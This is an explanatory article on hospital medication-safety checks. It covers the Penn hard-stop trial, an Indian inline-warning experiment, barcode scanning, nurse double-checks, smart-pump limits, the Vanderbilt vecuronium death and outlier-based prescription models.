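Lucca and Chan could both click past the warning about Garcia's antibiotic. A hard stop would have prevented that. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested such a block on the same antibiotic for patients who were also taking the blood thinner warfarin. It prevented far more orders than the hospital's usual safeguard, but an ethics board ended the trial early because some patients had gone without drugs they needed. A software company in India instead showed doctors warnings they could ignore.

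### A block on one pair of drugs

Patients who take Septra (trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole) with warfarin are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine, the university's hospital group, that this was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

The university's main hospital already had pharmacists phone any clinician who prescribed the two drugs together, but some clinicians continued to do so. In August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 junior doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals either to a new alert that blocked the order or to the usual phone call (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

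The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians with an urgent need had to phone the pharmacy, and those who wanted warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic had to stop the antibiotic first. Clinicians could skip the phone call for one reason, if the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They used this exemption for only seven alerts.

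Over six months, the block produced 194 alerts for 52 patients. In the comparison group, 148 orders for 44 patients would have triggered the alert. The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of the 194 blocked orders (57.2%) and 20 of the 148 comparison orders (13.5%).

With the block, the share of alerts followed by a reorder roughly halved, from 86.5% to 42.8%, which is a very large effect for an alert. Strom and Schinnar write that the block made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds.

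The ten-minute limit may have made the block look more effective than it was, because an order cancelled after a pharmacist rang half an hour later might not have counted as a success. The blocked group also had almost four alerts per patient. A doctor who tried the same order three times in quick succession and then gave up would have produced two failures and a success, so the 57.2% isn't the share of patients who avoided the combination.

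The block worked best in its first three months. Its success rate then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. Clinicians are very unlikely to have tired of this alert, because only 55 of the 985 in the blocked group ever triggered it, and those 55 did so an average of 3.5 times each. They may have learned from colleagues how to get an order through.

### Why the trial ended early

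The university's ethics board had at first been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether the comparison group should have to do without it. It eventually approved the trial on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended effects. They found four in the blocked group:

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
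- One patient received warfarin a day late.
- Another received warfarin three days late.

The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm. The board still considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial in February 2007, about a month early.

The trial's measure of success could not have revealed this problem, because a doctor who gave up an antibiotic the patient needed counted the same as one who gave up a dangerous combination. The researchers discovered the delays only because they looked for them separately.

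The ways to bypass the block may have caused some of the trouble. The message included an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but none for those who urgently needed warfarin, and two of the four delays involved warfarin. The exemption for Pneumocystis pneumonia could have helped the critically ill patient if the doctor wanted to prevent that infection. But the message, as Strom and Schinnar quote it, mentioned only the phone call.

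It is hard to say whether the board was right. Strom and Schinnar point out that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many had bled. Without that review, the board knew about the delays but not how much bleeding the block had prevented.

If the 44-point gap between the groups applied to patients as well as alerts, the block kept about 23 of the 52 patients from getting the combination. The bleeds prevented would outnumber the four delays only if more than one in six of those 23 patients would otherwise have bled. The real risk was probably lower than that over a short course of antibiotics. But a serious bleed can kill, while these four delays did no detectable harm, so preventing fewer bleeds might have been enough to justify the block.

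The hospitals went back to phone calls. When the trial's results came out in 2010, Penn Medicine said that about 300 of the hospitals' patients a year still received both drugs. Sometimes there was good reason for this, as with some HIV patients.

### Asking for a reason instead

The same group also tried a milder alert. Taking warfarin with ibuprofen or other non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) is risky because they too can cause bleeding. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared two warnings about this combination among 1,963 clinicians between August 2006 and December 2007. Some clinicians saw the commercial software's ordinary non-interruptive alert. The others saw a custom alert that, according to the trial's entry in a registry run by Veeva, made them pause and enter a specific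 reason for overriding it.

Clinicians dropped the drug after 25% of the custom alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the ordinary ones (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 22% higher with the custom alert, but the confidence interval runs from 31% lower to more than twice as high. The results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit from the custom alert, but not with one close to the block's effect.

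Both trials concerned warfarin, and they overlapped at the university's hospitals. Their different results suggest that the block worked because it stopped the order, and that an extra question does little on its own. A doctor who has already decided to prescribe a painkiller can type a reason in a few seconds. But the trials used different second drugs and different comparison groups, so this explanation is only an inference.

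Other hospitals have had similar results with hard stops. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reviewed 32 articles. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, four of the studies compared hard stops with alerts that users could override by giving a reason, and the hard stop did better in three. The fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference.

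None of the four studies compared how often patients were harmed. The best evidence for hard stops is therefore about what clinicians order, and it provides little information about the balance of injuries that worried the ethics board.

The review also found clinicians working around the blocks. In one study, a hard stop required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. They recorded it no more often than before, and some avoided the template. In another, researchers suspected staff of entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. A false entry can do more damage than an overridden alert, because the next clinician may rely on it. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) recommends including physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops, to reduce the risk of workarounds.

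### Warnings that Indian doctors could ignore

Until recently, nobody had good evidence on warnings that leave the doctor free to continue. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found four studies that tested only non-interruptive alerts. All four reported better prescribing, but none was a randomised trial.

In the preprint *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*, Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar (2026) report a randomised experiment on such warnings in India. The experiment ran on HealthPlix, which they describe as the country's largest electronic record system for doctors. HealthPlix employs Majumdar, supplied the data and has since made the warnings permanent, so the company has an interest in a favourable result.

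In the paper's example, a doctor prescribes methotrexate and then adds rabeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid. The methotrexate entry turns light red and a warning sign appears beside the rabeprazole. A line at the bottom of the screen lists the two substances and labels their interaction as major. The doctor can change the prescription or carry on without clicking anything. The warnings never appear on the patient's printed copy, and HealthPlix added a notice about this after testing the warnings with a small group of doctors.

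The experiment included 1,701 doctors who worked alone in their clinics and wrote at least 100 prescriptions a month. HealthPlix randomly chose 473 of them to see the warnings from 30 June 2022 and left the other 1,228 with the old screen. It kept the first group small because it feared the warnings might overload doctors and drive them away. After a month, it switched the warnings on for everyone. The analysis covers 2.81 million prescriptions, including those written in the nearly three months before the launch.

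### Where the 8.6% comes from

Shao and colleagues counted an error whenever a final prescription contained a pair of drugs listed in HealthPlix's database of major interactions, which the company compiled from standard references. The software could also check old prescriptions against the database, so the researchers knew how many listed pairs each doctor had prescribed before any warnings appeared.

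The two groups differed slightly from the start, probably by chance. Comparing them only after the launch would have shown almost 20% fewer errors among doctors with warnings, but most of that gap already existed. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares how much each group changed.

| Errors per doctor per day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
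| Doctors with warnings | 2.16 | 1.98 | −0.18 |
| Doctors without warnings | 2.45 | 2.46 | +0.01 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.19 |

This method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the warnings. Random assignment makes that likely, and the gap between the groups did not change significantly from week to week before the launch.

The full statistical model also adjusts for differences between doctors, the date and the number of medicines each doctor prescribed that day. It gives a reduction of 0.186 errors a day, which is 8.6% of the starting rate of 2.16. The confidence interval runs from about 4% to 14%.

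Adjusting for the number of medicines raises the estimated reduction in errors from 6.6%, or 0.142 errors a day, to 8.6%. Doctors with warnings prescribed about one more medicine a day than expected, and more medicines mean more chances for an interaction. The adjusted estimate is better if that increase was due to chance, which is consistent with the data. But if the warnings led doctors to add medicines, the unadjusted estimate is better because it includes the errors that came with them.

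For a single doctor, the effect is small. A doctor in the experiment saw about 17 patients a day and prescribed roughly one flagged pair for every eight patients. With the warnings, she prescribed one fewer flagged pair every five or six working days. More than 90% of the flagged pairs still reached patients.

No clinician reviewed those pairs, so some may have been justified. An "error" here is a match with the database, which means that a doctor who knowingly combines two drugs and monitors the patient is counted the same way as one who has forgotten the interaction. Dropping a useful drug just to clear the red text would also count as an improvement.

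The warnings apparently did not slow doctors down much, since the time between prescriptions did not change significantly. The number of patients who came back within seven days did not change significantly either, so there is no direct evidence that the warnings improved or harmed patients' health.

Shao and colleagues also claim savings of US$4.8 million a year and about 134 lives, but these figures are extrapolations to the whole of India. They multiplied a population of 1,307 million by a hospitalisation rate of 3.7%, by the 1% share of admissions due to drug interactions, and by the 8.6% reduction, which gives about 41,600 admissions avoided. They multiplied this by $115 per admission to get the savings and by a death rate of 0.32% to get the lives saved.

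The totals for money and lives saved are projected, not observed. They are based on the assumption that every prescriber in the country would see the warnings and respond as these doctors did, and that admissions would fall in proportion to flagged pairs. The 1% is also uncertain, because the paper describes it in one place as a share of all hospital admissions and in another as a share of those caused by adverse drug reactions. The second definition would make the savings far smaller.

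### Whether the doctors learned

A warning can reduce errors in two ways. The doctor may remove a drug after seeing it, or she may remember the warning and avoid that combination of drugs next time. The second would be more valuable because it would also protect patients when she works without the software.

To separate the two, Shao and colleagues excluded every prescription from which a doctor had removed a flagged drug. They compared the remaining prescriptions of doctors who saw warnings with all the prescriptions of doctors who did not. Errors were still lower by 0.222 a day among doctors who saw warnings. The researchers conclude that these doctors had learned to avoid the pairs, and call the figure a conservative estimate of learning.

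The comparison can produce this result even if nobody learns anything. Suppose each group writes 100 prescriptions, 10 of which contain a flagged pair, and the doctors who see warnings correct two of theirs. If the researchers exclude those two, that group has flagged pairs in 8 of 98 prescriptions, while the other group has them in 10 of 100. The first group appears to have learned, but its rate is lower only because the researchers removed two prescriptions that began with an error.

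The size of the estimate suggests the same problem. The estimated reduction from learning, 0.222, is larger than the total reduction, 0.186, even though it should be only part of it. The difference probably consists of other flagged pairs that remained in the corrected prescriptions and that the researchers dropped along with the corrections.

The researchers also split the errors by whether the doctor had prescribed the same pair since April. Repeated errors fell by 0.190 a day and new ones by 0.032, which they take as a sign that doctors applied what they had learned to unfamiliar pairs. But when they looked back only seven days for repeats, the two reductions were almost equal, at 0.118 and 0.106. Both analyses use the same uneven comparison.

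They also found that doctors with warnings wrote 0.49 more error-free prescriptions a day. But these doctors wrote 0.48 more prescriptions a day in total, so the extra error-free ones may just be the result of seeing more patients.

The timing is better evidence of learning. Among prescriptions without corrections, errors were no lower on the first day and clearly lower only by the fifth. If the reduction came only from excluding corrected prescriptions, it should have appeared as soon as doctors began correcting them. But doctors may have taken a few days to notice the warnings, which would produce the same delay.

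Comparing first drafts would show whether doctors had stopped writing the pairs, but the software kept only final prescriptions. HealthPlix could also have switched the warnings off for a random half of the doctors after a month; if errors had stayed low in that half, that would have shown the doctors had learned. Instead, everyone kept seeing the red warning text. The paper reports that errors were still down after eleven weeks, but by then there was no comparison group.

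### Why the two results can't be ranked

In roughly comparable terms, the block in Pennsylvania halved the share of orders that clinicians placed again, while the warnings in India cut flagged pairs by 8.6%. The experiments differed in almost every other way, so the comparison doesn't show that blocking works six times as well as warning.

| | Pennsylvania | India |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Two teaching hospitals | Clinics with a single doctor |
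| Drugs covered | One pair | All pairs in a database of major interactions |
| Comparison group | A pharmacist's phone call | No warning |
| Measure | Alerts after which the clinician did not reorder within ten minutes | Flagged pairs per doctor per day in final prescriptions |
| Result | 57.2% against 13.5% | 8.6% fewer |
| Length | Six months | One month |
| Treatment delays | Four found | Not measured |

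The researchers in Pennsylvania chose a drug pair that they considered unusually dangerous, and their block replaced a phone call that was already changing some orders. The Indian database covered many pairs, presumably including some that doctors prescribe knowingly. Blocking all of those pairs might have met much more resistance, and a red line of text about warfarin and Septra might have changed more than 8.6% of orders.

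A weak warning can also prevent more risky combinations than a strong one if it covers more of them. The block stopped about 85 more orders in six months than the phone call would have. If the 470 Indian doctors still active at the launch each worked about 26 days of the month, the warnings they received prevented roughly 2,300 flagged pairs. The amount of harm prevented in each case depends on how dangerous the pairs were, which neither experiment measured.

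Researchers could compare blocking with flagging directly by randomly assigning clinicians to a block, an inline warning or no warning for the same pair of drugs. They would then count injuries from the combination and delays in treatment.

### When a hard stop is defensible

Until someone runs that test, a hospital has to weigh the two kinds of harm itself. Blocking an order is better than flagging it when:

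wrong orders × extra share stopped by the block × harm from each > needed orders × share held up by the block × harm from each delay

An order is "wrong" if the patient would be better off without it. The harm from each wrong order is an average that includes the many patients who would have taken both drugs safely.

The table applies this to 100 orders for a risky pair of drugs. It uses the 44-point gap from the Pennsylvania study as the extra share of wrong orders stopped, although the researchers measured that gap relative to phone calls and counted all orders, whether or not they were needed. The other inputs are invented.

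| Needed orders per 100 | Share of these held up | Extra wrong orders stopped | Needed orders held up | The block is better if a wrong order does, on average, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 35 | 5 | 0.14 times the harm of a delay |
| 20 | 5% | 35 | 1 | 0.03 times |
| 80 | 25% | 9 | 20 | 2.3 times |
| 80 | 5% | 9 | 4 | 0.45 times |

Blocking an order makes sense only if the harm from a wrong order is severe, and likely enough that the average harm is high. Blocking a drug combination that kills one patient in a million would mostly cause delays. The choice also depends on how urgently the patient needs the drug. A day without a painkiller for a sprained ankle matters less than a day without an antibiotic for a serious infection.

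For a block to be justified, valid exceptions have to be few or the software has to recognise them. If needed orders rise from 20 to 80 in every 100, the harm per wrong order must be 16 times as great to justify the block. Software that checked the diagnosis could have automatically allowed the antibiotic for HIV patients, so the block would have delayed fewer needed orders.

The route to approval also has to be quick. Penn Medicine describes the trial's route as deliberately inconvenient. Inconvenience discourages doctors who have no good reason for an order, but it also delays those who do. A pharmacist who answers within minutes, including at night, can refuse unjustified orders without holding up the rest. For drugs that cause harm over days, the software could release one dose and require approval before the next.

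ISMP's recommended hard stop on daily methotrexate meets these conditions well, because the error can kill and a pharmacist can usually confirm the main exception, cancer, from the record. A block on extreme overdoses like Garcia's would also be easy to defend. Hard stops are poorly suited to most drug interactions, because doctors often have good reasons to combine the drugs and can watch for side effects. An inline warning like HealthPlix's is safer for those, even if it changes few prescriptions.

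Hard stops also have to be rare. In one study reviewed by Powers and colleagues, the researchers attributed clinicians' acceptance of the hard stop to how rarely it appeared. A hospital that adds a hard stop should look for delayed treatments from the first day, as the researchers in Pennsylvania did, because an order that a doctor abandons leaves little trace in the record.

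## Checks at the bedside

A hard stop on the ordering screen can't prevent an error made later, when a nurse takes the drug from the shelf, measures the dose and gives it. Nobody checks the drug after the nurse, so an error that the bedside checks miss reaches the patient.

### Barcode scanning

In Poon and colleagues' *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses at a US academic medical centre that was introducing barcode scanning combined with an electronic record of each patient's drugs. Two clinicians judged which errors could have harmed the patient.

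| | Without the system | With the system | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving drugs, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% | 41.4% |
| Potentially harmful errors, apart from timing | 3.1% | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| Errors in copying out orders | 6.1% | 0% | 100% |

If the system caused the whole difference, it prevented about one error per 21 doses and one potentially harmful error per 67. By comparison, typing in the patient's details would prevent about one wrong-patient order per 1,350 ordering sessions on the wards in Adelman's 2019 trial. This comparison makes scanning look better than it should, because Poon's observers counted many kinds of error, while Adelman counted only wrong-patient orders that clinicians cancelled. But nurses' errors are evidently common enough to justify a few seconds of scanning per dose.

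The study compared units with and without the system but did not randomise them, so other differences between the units may have contributed to the results. It also can't separate the effect of the scanner from that of the electronic record. Copying errors, for example, presumably disappeared because staff no longer had to copy orders by hand, which is unrelated to barcode scanning.

Nurses with scanners still made errors in 6.8% of doses. A scanner can't detect when a nurse injects a drug too fast, and if the order itself is wrong, as it was in San Francisco, the scan confirms that the drug matches the wrong order.

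Later evidence is less clear. Macquarie University's *Bar code medication administration systems* (2013) found inconsistent results among controlled observational studies, and noted that the evidence for fewer errors came from voluntary incident reports. Barakat and Franklin (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, compared two similar surgical wards in a UK hospital, one with barcode scanning and one without. Drug rounds seemed to take no longer with scanning, and nurses identified patients more often than the 74% rate on the ward without it. Because the study had only one ward of each kind, some of the difference may be due to the staff rather than the scanning.

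Scanning also protects patients only when nurses do it properly. Macquarie University blames faulty barcodes and poor design for much of the misuse. A nurse whose scanner rejects a crumpled packet has a patient waiting and is sure what the packet contains, so she types in the code or skips the scan. If the trolley doesn't fit beside the bed, she may scan a spare copy of the wristband in the corridor. The software then records a correct scan, although nobody has checked who is in the bed.

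van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, set out to measure how such workarounds relate to errors in four Dutch hospitals. A hospital that only counts completed scans would miss the spare wristband altogether.

### A second nurse who already knows the answer

Children's hospitals have long required a second nurse to check many drugs. The benefit of this check depends on what the second nurse knows beforehand.

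Suppose a doctor prescribes 180 mg of paracetamol for a toddler. That is 7.5 ml of the usual syrup, which contains 24 mg per ml, but only 3.6 ml of a stronger one containing 50 mg per ml. A nurse picks up the stronger bottle by mistake, draws up 7.5 ml and asks a colleague, "180 mg, so that's 7.5 ml, right?" The colleague does the sum for the usual syrup and agrees, and the child gets 375 mg, about twice the prescribed dose.

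This is a primed check, because the first nurse has revealed her answer. In an independent check, her colleague would read the order and the bottle herself, work out the volume, and only then compare it with the syringe.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports that nurses in the study complied with the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent.

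Most double-checks were primed, and errors were no less frequent or severe after a primed check than when one nurse checked alone. According to IVTeam's *Double-checking and medication administration errors*, which reproduces the study's abstract, double-checks averaged 6.4 minutes each. At that rate, a ward that double-checks 100 doses a day would spend nearly 11 hours a day on them.

Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) was observational, and hospitals tend to require two nurses for the more dangerous or complicated drugs, which could hide a small benefit. In contrast to the study's other results, errors were less likely and less serious when nurses did a second check that the hospital did not require. A nurse who asks for help because a dose puzzles her probably wants her colleague to check it carefully. But nurses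 who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general, or have had a quieter shift.

Nurses have practical reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which draws on observations and interviews in children's units, describes primed checks as a way to get the two signatures the hospital wanted when time and staff were short. The nurses were also familiar with many of the drugs. One said of a dose she had given for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Her reasoning works for a dose that hasn't changed, but the same habit would carry over to one that someone had changed on Thursday.

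Making the checks independent would not solve every problem. In a randomised simulation, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), independent checks helped experienced nurses find more errors but made no such difference for early-career nurses. The checks also took about five minutes longer per set of drugs. The paper also mentions social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when someone else shares the task.

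The rest of the evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 studies, ten of them observational. Based on the available evidence, hospitals would do better to reserve independent checks for a short list of dangerous drugs, and have an experienced nurse do them, than to require two signatures for everything.

### Dose limits on infusion pumps

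An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate the nurse sets. "Smart" pumps compare that rate with limits for the drug. Nurses can confirm and continue past a soft limit, but a hard limit requires them to reprogram the pump. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* points out that they can bypass even a hard limit by running the pump without the dose-checking software.

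*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* examined more than 370,000 infusion starts in a neonatal intensive care unit from 2014 to 2016. Staff overrode 79% of the soft alerts for high doses, but they reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after one of these alerts. The hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose.

The soft limits therefore changed 13 times as many infusions as the hard limits, although staff dismissed about four in five soft-limit alerts. The hard limits stopped the errors most likely to kill. A unit that judged its soft limits by the override rate alone might switch them off and lose those 2,093 corrections, though nobody knows how many of them prevented harm to the babies.

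Most infusion errors are not extreme overdoses. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital-wide survey by Husch and colleagues that found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. They estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. A rate can be wrong for the patient and still fall within the pump's limits, and a stand-alone pump can't detect which drug is in the bag.

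A pump limit and a barcode scan cover different errors because they draw on different information.

| Check | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode scan | Packet and wristband with the order | A wrong order |
| Primed second nurse | The dose with the first nurse's answer | Any error that makes the answer look right |
| Independent second nurse | The dose with her own reading of the order | A wrong order she lacks the knowledge to question |
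| Pump limit | The programmed rate with the usual range | A wrong rate within the range, or the wrong drug in the bag |

Scanning the same packet again would add almost nothing, but a dose limit on the pump could stop an overdose that the doctor ordered and the scanner confirmed, because the limit doesn't depend on the order.

### The death of Charlene Murphey

Nurses in most US hospitals take drugs from a computerised cabinet. Normally the cabinet opens only for drugs that a pharmacist has approved for the patient. In an emergency, the nurse can use an override to take a drug without waiting for that approval.

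On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, used the override on a drug cabinet to get a sedative and took out a paralysing drug instead. Her patient, Charlene Murphey, was 75 and recovering from a brain bleed. Murphey was claustrophobic and had asked for something to calm her before a scan, so a doctor ordered Versed, a brand of midazolam. Federal inspectors later reconstructed the afternoon's events from the cabinet's log and staff interviews.

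| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.47 pm | The order for Versed enters the system |
| 2.49 pm | A pharmacist approves it, which makes the drug available under Murphey's name |
| 2.59 pm | Vaught takes vecuronium from the cabinet, using the override |
| Unknown | Vaught injects the drug in the radiology department |
| 3.29 pm | Staff call the emergency team to Murphey, who has no pulse |

Vaught had looked for Versed under Murphey's name and not found it. The drug had been there for up to ten minutes, but the cabinet used generic names and listed it as "midazolam". She switched to the override, typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the list, which was vecuronium. She was explaining a swallowing test to a trainee at the time.

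Accounts of the warnings differ. The hospital's patient safety manager described two to the inspectors: a window indicating that the drug was not on Murphey's list, and a red box indicating that overrides were for urgent orders. According to court documents described by Advisory Board (2022), there were five or more warnings, and they indicated that the drug was a paralysing agent.

Neither of the warnings the manager described could have shown Vaught that she had the wrong drug. She already believed that Versed was missing from Murphey's list, so she expected a message saying the drug was not on it. A warning about paralysis would have contradicted her belief that she had Versed, if she had read it.

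Vaught had further chances to notice that she had the wrong drug when she handled the vial. Its red cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT", and it held a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid. She read the mixing instructions on the back but told inspectors that she did not recheck the name.

A barcode scan would very probably have caught the error, because the order was correct and the vial would not have matched it. But Vanderbilt was installing scanners one department at a time, and radiology, which was next, did not have them yet.

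Monitoring Murphey might also have saved her. The radiology nurses had declined to give the sedative because they thought she would need monitoring, but a ward nurse said that was unnecessary. Vaught gave the injection and left. Staff could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was too poor to show whether she was breathing. A technician guessed that she was alone for about 30 minutes. She died early the next morning.

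The same ward nurse discovered the mix-up. Vaught handed him the bag containing the used vial, and within 15 minutes he had seen that it was vecuronium. By then Murphey's heart had stopped and restarted, which gave the nurse more reason to look closely, but he only had to read the label. The hospital policy that inspectors reviewed in 2018 classed vecuronium as high-alert and called for an independent double-check of some high-alert drugs when the electronic system prompted it. Nobody noticed that the vial was labeled as the wrong drug before Vaught gave the injection.

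### The nurse or the hospital

In March 2022 a jury found Vaught guilty of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022). She had already lost her nursing licence and faced up to eight years in prison. The judge gave her three years' probation and agreed to expunge the conviction if she completed it, as KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports.

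The prosecution treated the override as reckless, but whether it was depends largely on how unusual overrides were. Vaught had told the state nursing board, "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day", and said the hospital told nurses to do it because a software upgrade was delaying the cabinets. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that another former Vanderbilt nurse, a prosecution witness, confirmed the delays. Leanna Craft, a nurse educator on the neurological intensive care unit, also said nurses commonly used overrides, according to Advisory Board.

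Vanderbilt's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the technical problems weeks before Murphey's death. Both accounts can be true, since nurses who have overridden the cabinet every day for weeks may well keep doing so after the delays end.

Vaught's lawyer argued that she could not have recklessly ignored the warnings if she honestly believed she had the right drug. The verdict fits that argument, because recklessness means disregarding a known risk, while negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. The district attorney's office, quoted in The Vanderbilt Hustler (2022), said the jury had found her care far below that of "a reasonable and prudent nurse". That finding seems right, since a nurse should read the name on a vial before injecting the drug.

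The lawyer also questioned whether vecuronium had killed Murphey. The county's chief medical examiner concluded that it had, but he could not establish how much she received. A Vanderbilt neurologist testified that the brain injury alone might have caused her death.

Vanderbilt received no penalty for the error, although a state investigator testified that the health department had found the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility". The hospital had not reported the error to regulators, though the law required it to, and had not mentioned vecuronium to the medical examiner. The government learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip.

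ISMP opposed the prosecution, as the patient safety organisation ECRI describes in *ISMP Calls for a System-Based Response to Errors, Not Criminal Prosecution*. The American Nurses Association warned that the prosecution would discourage staff from admitting mistakes. In *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors*, ECRI argues that punishment can't deter errors because nobody plans them.

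That argument holds for picking the wrong drug from a list, which was a slip, but it is less convincing for the override, which nurses choose to use. After the trial, one travel nurse told KFF Health News that she would no longer override the cabinet for anything beyond basic saline, even if that delayed a patient's care. The prosecution changed her behaviour, but it made her avoid justified overrides as well as careless ones.

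Vaught told the doctors about her mistake the same afternoon and reported it in the hospital's system, but the hospital kept the error from regulators. Nurses who watched the trial may wonder whether to report their own mistakes. If they don't, hospitals will lose the reports they need to find faults like the two-letter search.

The nurse and the hospital can both be to blame, but blaming each leads to a different remedy. Removing Vaught from nursing protects her future patients but not those of other nurses who type "VE".

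### Keeping the override for emergencies

KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (2022) found at least seven more cases since Vaught's arrest in which hospital staff typed three letters or fewer and took the wrong drug. One involved the same two drugs as Vaught's case. Hospitals don't have to report most mix-ups, so the real number is probably much higher.

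ISMP wants cabinets to require users to type the first five letters of a drug's name. Three letters would have separated Versed from vecuronium, but Versed and verapamil, a heart drug, both start with "VER". Michael Cohen, ISMP's president emeritus, says five would eliminate nearly all such errors because few cabinets hold two drugs that share their first five letters. Omnicell, one of the two main manufacturers, added a five-letter option in 2020 but left it switched off by default. The other, BD, raised its default to three letters in 2019 and planned to move to five in 2022.

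Longer searches delay nurses, sometimes in emergencies. The spelling of tranexamic acid, which helps stop bleeding, slowed nurses at Ballad Health, a hospital chain in Tennessee and Virginia. A nurse near Atlanta spent almost 20 minutes trying to get Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen. Software that accepted a missing hyphen or a common misspelling would prevent much of this delay, provided it never substituted a different drug.

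The Atlanta nurse would rather have hospitals store drugs like vecuronium separately than make everything else harder to search for. Vanderbilt took a step in that direction by removing vecuronium from its override list. It left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because staff may need it within moments to put in a breathing tube. When inspectors visited in November 2018, a pharmacist showed them that typing "RO" still opened the drawer, although the bin inside carried an orange warning about paralysis.

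The hospital had a good reason to keep rocuronium within reach, but it could have added a check that takes a second or two, such as a prompt on the cabinet reading "Is this patient on a ventilator, or about to be?" A doctor's team preparing to insert a breathing tube would answer yes immediately. Vaught was collecting a drug for a woman who was awake and breathing, so answering yes, unlike dismissing either of the warnings the safety manager described, would have contradicted what she knew about her patient.

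Such a question works only if nurses see it rarely. If they need the override to get a bag of fluids, as Vaught said they did, they will learn to click through any prompt. Fluids and other low-risk supplies should not need an override. A hospital can also count its overrides by drug and reason, and check how many were emergencies. If most were not, the ordinary way of getting drugs is probably too slow, and speeding it up would do more good than adding another warning to the override.

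## Using prediction models to choose which prescriptions to flag

Some companies use prediction models to flag only the most suspicious prescriptions, hoping that doctors will read the few alerts that remain.

MedAware, an Israeli company, makes one such system. Gidi Stein, a doctor, co-founded the company in 2012 after a nine-year-old boy died because his doctor had accidentally prescribed the wrong drug. "The physician clicked on the wrong button," Stein told MedCity News (2018).

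### How an outlier model differs from a rule

A rule catches only the errors its writer anticipated. Suppose a doctor means to order azithromycin, an antibiotic, for a woman with a chest infection, but clicks on azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system. The woman has no allergy to azathioprine and takes nothing that interacts with it, and the dose is ordinary, so rules about allergies, interactions and doses produce no alert. A pharmacist could write a rule for this pair of names, but doctors can make thousands of other wrong clicks.

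An outlier model compares the order with past ones instead. As *Better medicine through machine learning* explains, it uses historical data to estimate what is likely in a given context, and flags an order whose probability in that context is very small. One simple way to do this is to calculate a ratio:

ratio = share of similar patients who get the drug ÷ share of all patients who get it

The model divides the share of similar patients who take a drug by the share of all patients who take it, so that it doesn't flag a drug merely because few people take it. It flags any ratio below 0.1. In the table, which uses invented numbers, "similar patients" are those with a chest infection and no recorded disease that azathioprine treats.

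| Order | Share of similar patients | Share of all patients | Ratio | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azithromycin, as intended | 20% | 2% | 10 | No |
| Azathioprine, by a wrong click | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.05 | Yes |
| Azathioprine for a liver disease missing from the record | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.05 | Yes |
| Amoxicillin for an infection that is really viral | 30% | 5% | 6 | No |

Unlike a rule based on what pharmacologists know about a drug, an outlier model flags prescriptions that differ from what doctors usually prescribe. It can catch a drug selected by a wrong click, but it can also flag a correct treatment if nothing in the patient's record explains it. It can miss mistakes that doctors often make, such as prescribing a useless antibiotic for a viral infection.

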